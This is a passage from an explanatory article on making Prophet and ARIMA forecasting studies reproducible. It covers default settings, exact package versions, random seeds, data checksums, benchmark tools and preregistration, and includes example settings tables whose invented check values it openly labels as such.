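Defaults are useful because many people who need forecasts have no training in time series, and a sensible default protects them from bad mistakes. Given three years of daily sales, Prophet uses the dates to include weekly and yearly curves automatically, while sktime's automatic ARIMA assumes no seasonality unless the user supplies a period. Defaults also make departures visible. If a script changes only τ, readers know which decision to question, provided they know what the other settings were.

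### What defaults hide

The usage example on PyPI, the main archive of Python packages, creates a model with `Prophet()` and no settings. In version 1.1.6 this call accepts 18 settings, so omitting them means accepting 18 defaults. Shapiro and Panvelwala set six of the settings for Tesla and five for the retail data.

Some of Prophet's defaults depend on other settings. According to CRAN's manual for the R version, if the analyst adds a regressor such as price without setting how strongly to shrink its effect towards zero, Prophet uses the holiday setting. Changing the holiday setting therefore changes the price effect as well. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of prophet*, holiday effects in version 1.1.5 also become multiplicative when seasonality does, unless the user sets them separately.

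Other defaults come from outside Prophet. Since version 1.1.4, Prophet for Python has taken its built-in national holidays entirely from a separate package called holidays. The version of that package can affect the forecast, but Shapiro and Panvelwala's environment file doesn't list it.

A complete record therefore includes the settings that the analyst left at their defaults. The two records below are for forecasts of the shop's sales. Both forecasts use a file of 1,096 daily totals with no missing days and the same file of 12 holidays. Both models train on sales from 1 January 2023 to 2 October 2025 and forecast the next 90 days without transforming the sales. The selected ARIMA model and the check values are invented.

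The ARIMA record uses auto.arima from forecast 9.0.2, running in R 4.5.2.

| ARIMA setting | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal period | 7 | analyst |
| Yearly cycle | 10 pairs of Fourier terms, period 365.25 | analyst |
| Holidays | 12 indicators, no surrounding days | analyst |
| Highest p, q / P, Q | 5 / 2 | default |
| Highest d / D | 2 / 1 | default |
| Highest p + q + P + Q | 5, full search only | default |
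| Starting p, q / P, Q | 2 / 1 | default |
| Choice of d / D | KPSS / seasonal strength | default |
| Non-stationary and seasonal models | both allowed | default |
| Mean and drift | both allowed | default |
| Criterion | AICc | default |
| Search | stepwise, up to 94 models | default |
| Approximation during search | off | analyst |
| Shortening of the series during search | none | default |
| Estimation | conditional sum of squares, then maximum likelihood | default |
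| Intervals | 80%, from the normal formula | analyst |
| If the fit fails | seasonal naive forecast | analyst |
| Selected errors | (1,0,1)(0,1,1) with drift | program |
| Check value | 561.4 items on 3 October 2025 | program |

The Prophet record uses Prophet 1.1.6 with Python 3.11.9, pandas 2.2.3, NumPy 1.26.4 and CmdStan 2.33.1, which fits the model. This version of Prophet still misreads dates in microseconds, so the record must include the time unit.

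| Prophet setting | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of dates | nanoseconds | analyst |
| Trend | linear | default |
| Changepoints | 25, evenly spread over the first 80% | default |
| τ | 0.05 | default |
| Yearly cycle | automatic: on, 10 pairs | default |
| Weekly cycle | automatic: on, 3 pairs | default |
| Cycle within the day | automatic: off | default |
| Seasonal effects | additive | default |
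| Prior scale for seasonal effects | 10 | default |
| Holidays | 12 from the file, no surrounding days | analyst |
| Prior scale for holidays | 10 | default |
| Holiday effects | same as seasonal effects: additive | default |
| Scaling of sales | divided by the largest absolute value | default |
| Estimation | single best estimate, L-BFGS optimiser | default |
| Fitting program | CmdStan | default |
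| Intervals | 80%, from 1,000 simulations | default |
| Random seed | 42, set just before forecasting | analyst |
| If the fit fails | seasonal naive forecast | analyst |
| Check value | 566.9 items on 3 October 2025 | program |

A prior scale controls how freely effects can move away from zero. Check values help because someone who repeats the analysis and gets a different forecast for 3 October will know at once that something has changed. The analyst should publish several check values, including some for dates far from the forecast origin.

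### Exact versions and minimum versions

Shapiro and Panvelwala's paper is dated 13 January 2026. pandas 3.0 came out eight days later. The study's minimum version requirements allow this release, but it can stop the study's code with an error because it removed the "method" setting from fillna (pandas, *What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)*, 2026).

That error is easy to notice and fix, but another change in the same release can corrupt results without warning. pandas now stores dates in microseconds when it reads them from text. The environment file also allows Prophet 1.1.5, which requires nanoseconds. Someone who keeps that version, upgrades pandas and repairs the fillna line could get corrupted seasonal curves for the retail data.

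Small version differences also matter, so recording only "pandas 3" is too vague. When a script converts whole seconds into dates, pandas 2 stores the result in nanoseconds, 3.0 in seconds and 3.1 in microseconds. pandas' *What's new in 3.0.5 (July 22, 2026)* (2026) lists a fix for a fault that could crash version 3.0.4 when handling dates.

KNIME, a data-analysis platform that pandas 3.0 also broke, advised affected users to install a pandas version below 3. This upper limit avoids the immediate problem but still allows many versions. A lock file is safer because it lists the exact version of every package, including dependencies.

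Keeping a study on an old software version means missing later corrections. Prophet is still actively maintained. Its developers released Python version 1.5.0 on 5 October 2026, and R Observatory recorded repository activity on 13 October and 450 open issues. The R release by Duong, Taylor and Letham lists Cuong Duong as maintainer in place of Sean Taylor. But according to pepy.tech, about 43% of Python downloads in the last quarter were of versions older than 1.3.0, which fixed the date problem, though some of these downloads came from automated systems. The best solution is to keep the old environment to reproduce the published numbers and rerun the study in a current one to show any differences.

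### Seeds, optimisers and saved models

A random seed makes a program draw the same random numbers each time. With default settings, Prophet's main forecast doesn't need a seed, but its intervals do because they come from simulations. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 items, the upper end of an 80% interval based on 1,000 simulations varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.2 items. With 10,000 simulations, this falls to 0.7 items. ARIMA's usual intervals come from a formula, so they don't vary between runs.

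Setting a seed once at the top of a script doesn't always make Prophet's intervals reproducible. If the analyst later adds another step that draws random numbers, the intervals change even though the seed is the same. They can also change between versions of Prophet. According to ecosyste.ms, version 1.1.1 introduced a new way of simulating future trends.

Setting a random seed doesn't remove differences between optimisers or computers. PyPI offers five compiled versions of Prophet 1.5.0, for different processors and operating systems. Small numerical differences between them usually don't matter, but the tolerance has to be small enough for the conclusion being checked. Shapiro and Panvelwala accept differences of up to 0.0001 in RMSE. On the Tesla data, ARIMA(1,1,1) and ARIMA(2,1,2) differ by only that amount, so a reproduction could reverse their order and still meet this standard.

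Saving the fitted model avoids some of this, because other people can make forecasts without estimating the coefficients again. Shapiro and Panvelwala save their Prophet models as text files, but their example doesn't compare the reloaded model's forecasts with the originals. Readers also need the code and training data to check whether the fitting procedure would produce the same coefficients again. Newer software can also drop support for some older file formats. For example, pandas 3.0 no longer supports objects that versions before 1.0 saved in Python's pickle format.

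A container stores the operating system's libraries as well as the packages. Prophet's developers provide instructions for building one, but if those instructions install the latest version of each package, rebuilding the container next year may produce a different environment. Researchers should therefore save the finished container along with the instructions. Even with the same container, results may differ slightly between processors.

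### Keeping the original data

A script that downloads its data every time it runs can get different values even if the code never changes. For example, Tesla's split-adjusted 2019 prices downloaded shortly before the August 2022 split are three times as high as the same prices downloaded today. Economic statistics can also change when an agency revises old figures.

The analyst should save the file used in the study and publish its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If even one value changes, the checksum will almost certainly change. When a licence forbids sharing the data, publishing the checksum, download date and number of rows at least lets others check whether they have the same file.

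### What benchmark software can fix

Shared software can remove many small differences between studies. sktime gives different forecasting methods the same interface and provides tools for rolling-origin tests, but the user still chooses the origins, the seasonal period and how to handle failures. By default, its evaluation function records a missing score when a fit fails. An ordinary average in pandas skips that score, so the failed method's average leaves out difficult periods that still count for the other methods.

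GluonTS, a Python library from Amazon, supplies public datasets with a predefined split and horizon, as well as common error measures. For each task, fev, the software behind fev-bench, also defines the forecast origins and the extra inputs a model may use. Neither tool determines whether an ARIMA benchmark has suitable seasonal terms or enough time to search for them.

A shared interface can also add its own defaults. Another Python toolkit, aeon, accepts series without dates for its version of Prophet and treats their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on) as days since 1 January 2000. If the shop's analyst passed in the sales without dates and used the built-in US holidays, the model would place Thanksgiving 2024 on 22 November, six days too early.

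### Fixing the plan and reporting a range

A complete record shows what researchers did, but not whether they made those choices after seeing the results. A preregistered protocol, like the plan that Ebrahim and colleagues froze, helps readers check this. It should set the datasets, forecast origins, model specifications, main error measure and rule for handling failed model fits.

Preregistration is less convincing for old public data, because the researchers may already know which methods do well on them. The shop's analyst could avoid this by publishing a plan on 2 October and waiting until 31 December to score the forecasts. This requires a long wait for a test from only one origin, so a study could combine it with tests on past data.

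The protocol can also require results for a range of plausible specifications. Suppose the analyst tests 12 versions of each method, and the MAE runs from 52 to 63 for ARIMA and from 50 to 61 for Prophet. Reporting only one version of each could put Prophet 21% ahead (50 against 63) or ARIMA 15% ahead (52 against 61). Publishing all 24 results would show that the settings matter more than the choice between the two methods. The protocol should still name one version of each as the main comparison, so that nobody can choose which versions to compare after seeing the results.

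The following table lists what a study should report.

| Item to report | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Data file, checksum and download date | Readers unknowingly use revised or different data |
| Treatment of gaps, closed days and transformations | The methods train on different values |
| Origins, horizons and refitting rule | One method gets newer information |
| Seasonal periods and regressors | A missing calendar pattern makes the benchmark weak |
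| Orders, constant and search limits | Readers fit a different ARIMA model under the same name |
| All other settings, including defaults | A new version changes a hidden choice |
| Holiday dates in a file | An updated package changes the holiday list |
| Exact versions of all packages | The code stops or silently gives different forecasts |
| Seed and number of simulations | Intervals change between runs |
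| Optimiser, starting values and warnings | A poor fit passes for the best one |
| Rule for failed fits and their number | Difficult periods disappear from one method's average |
| Every forecast with its origin and date | Nobody can recalculate the errors |
| Dated protocol and list of changes | Researchers choose the comparison after seeing the results |
| Results for all planned specifications | One lucky setting decides the ranking |
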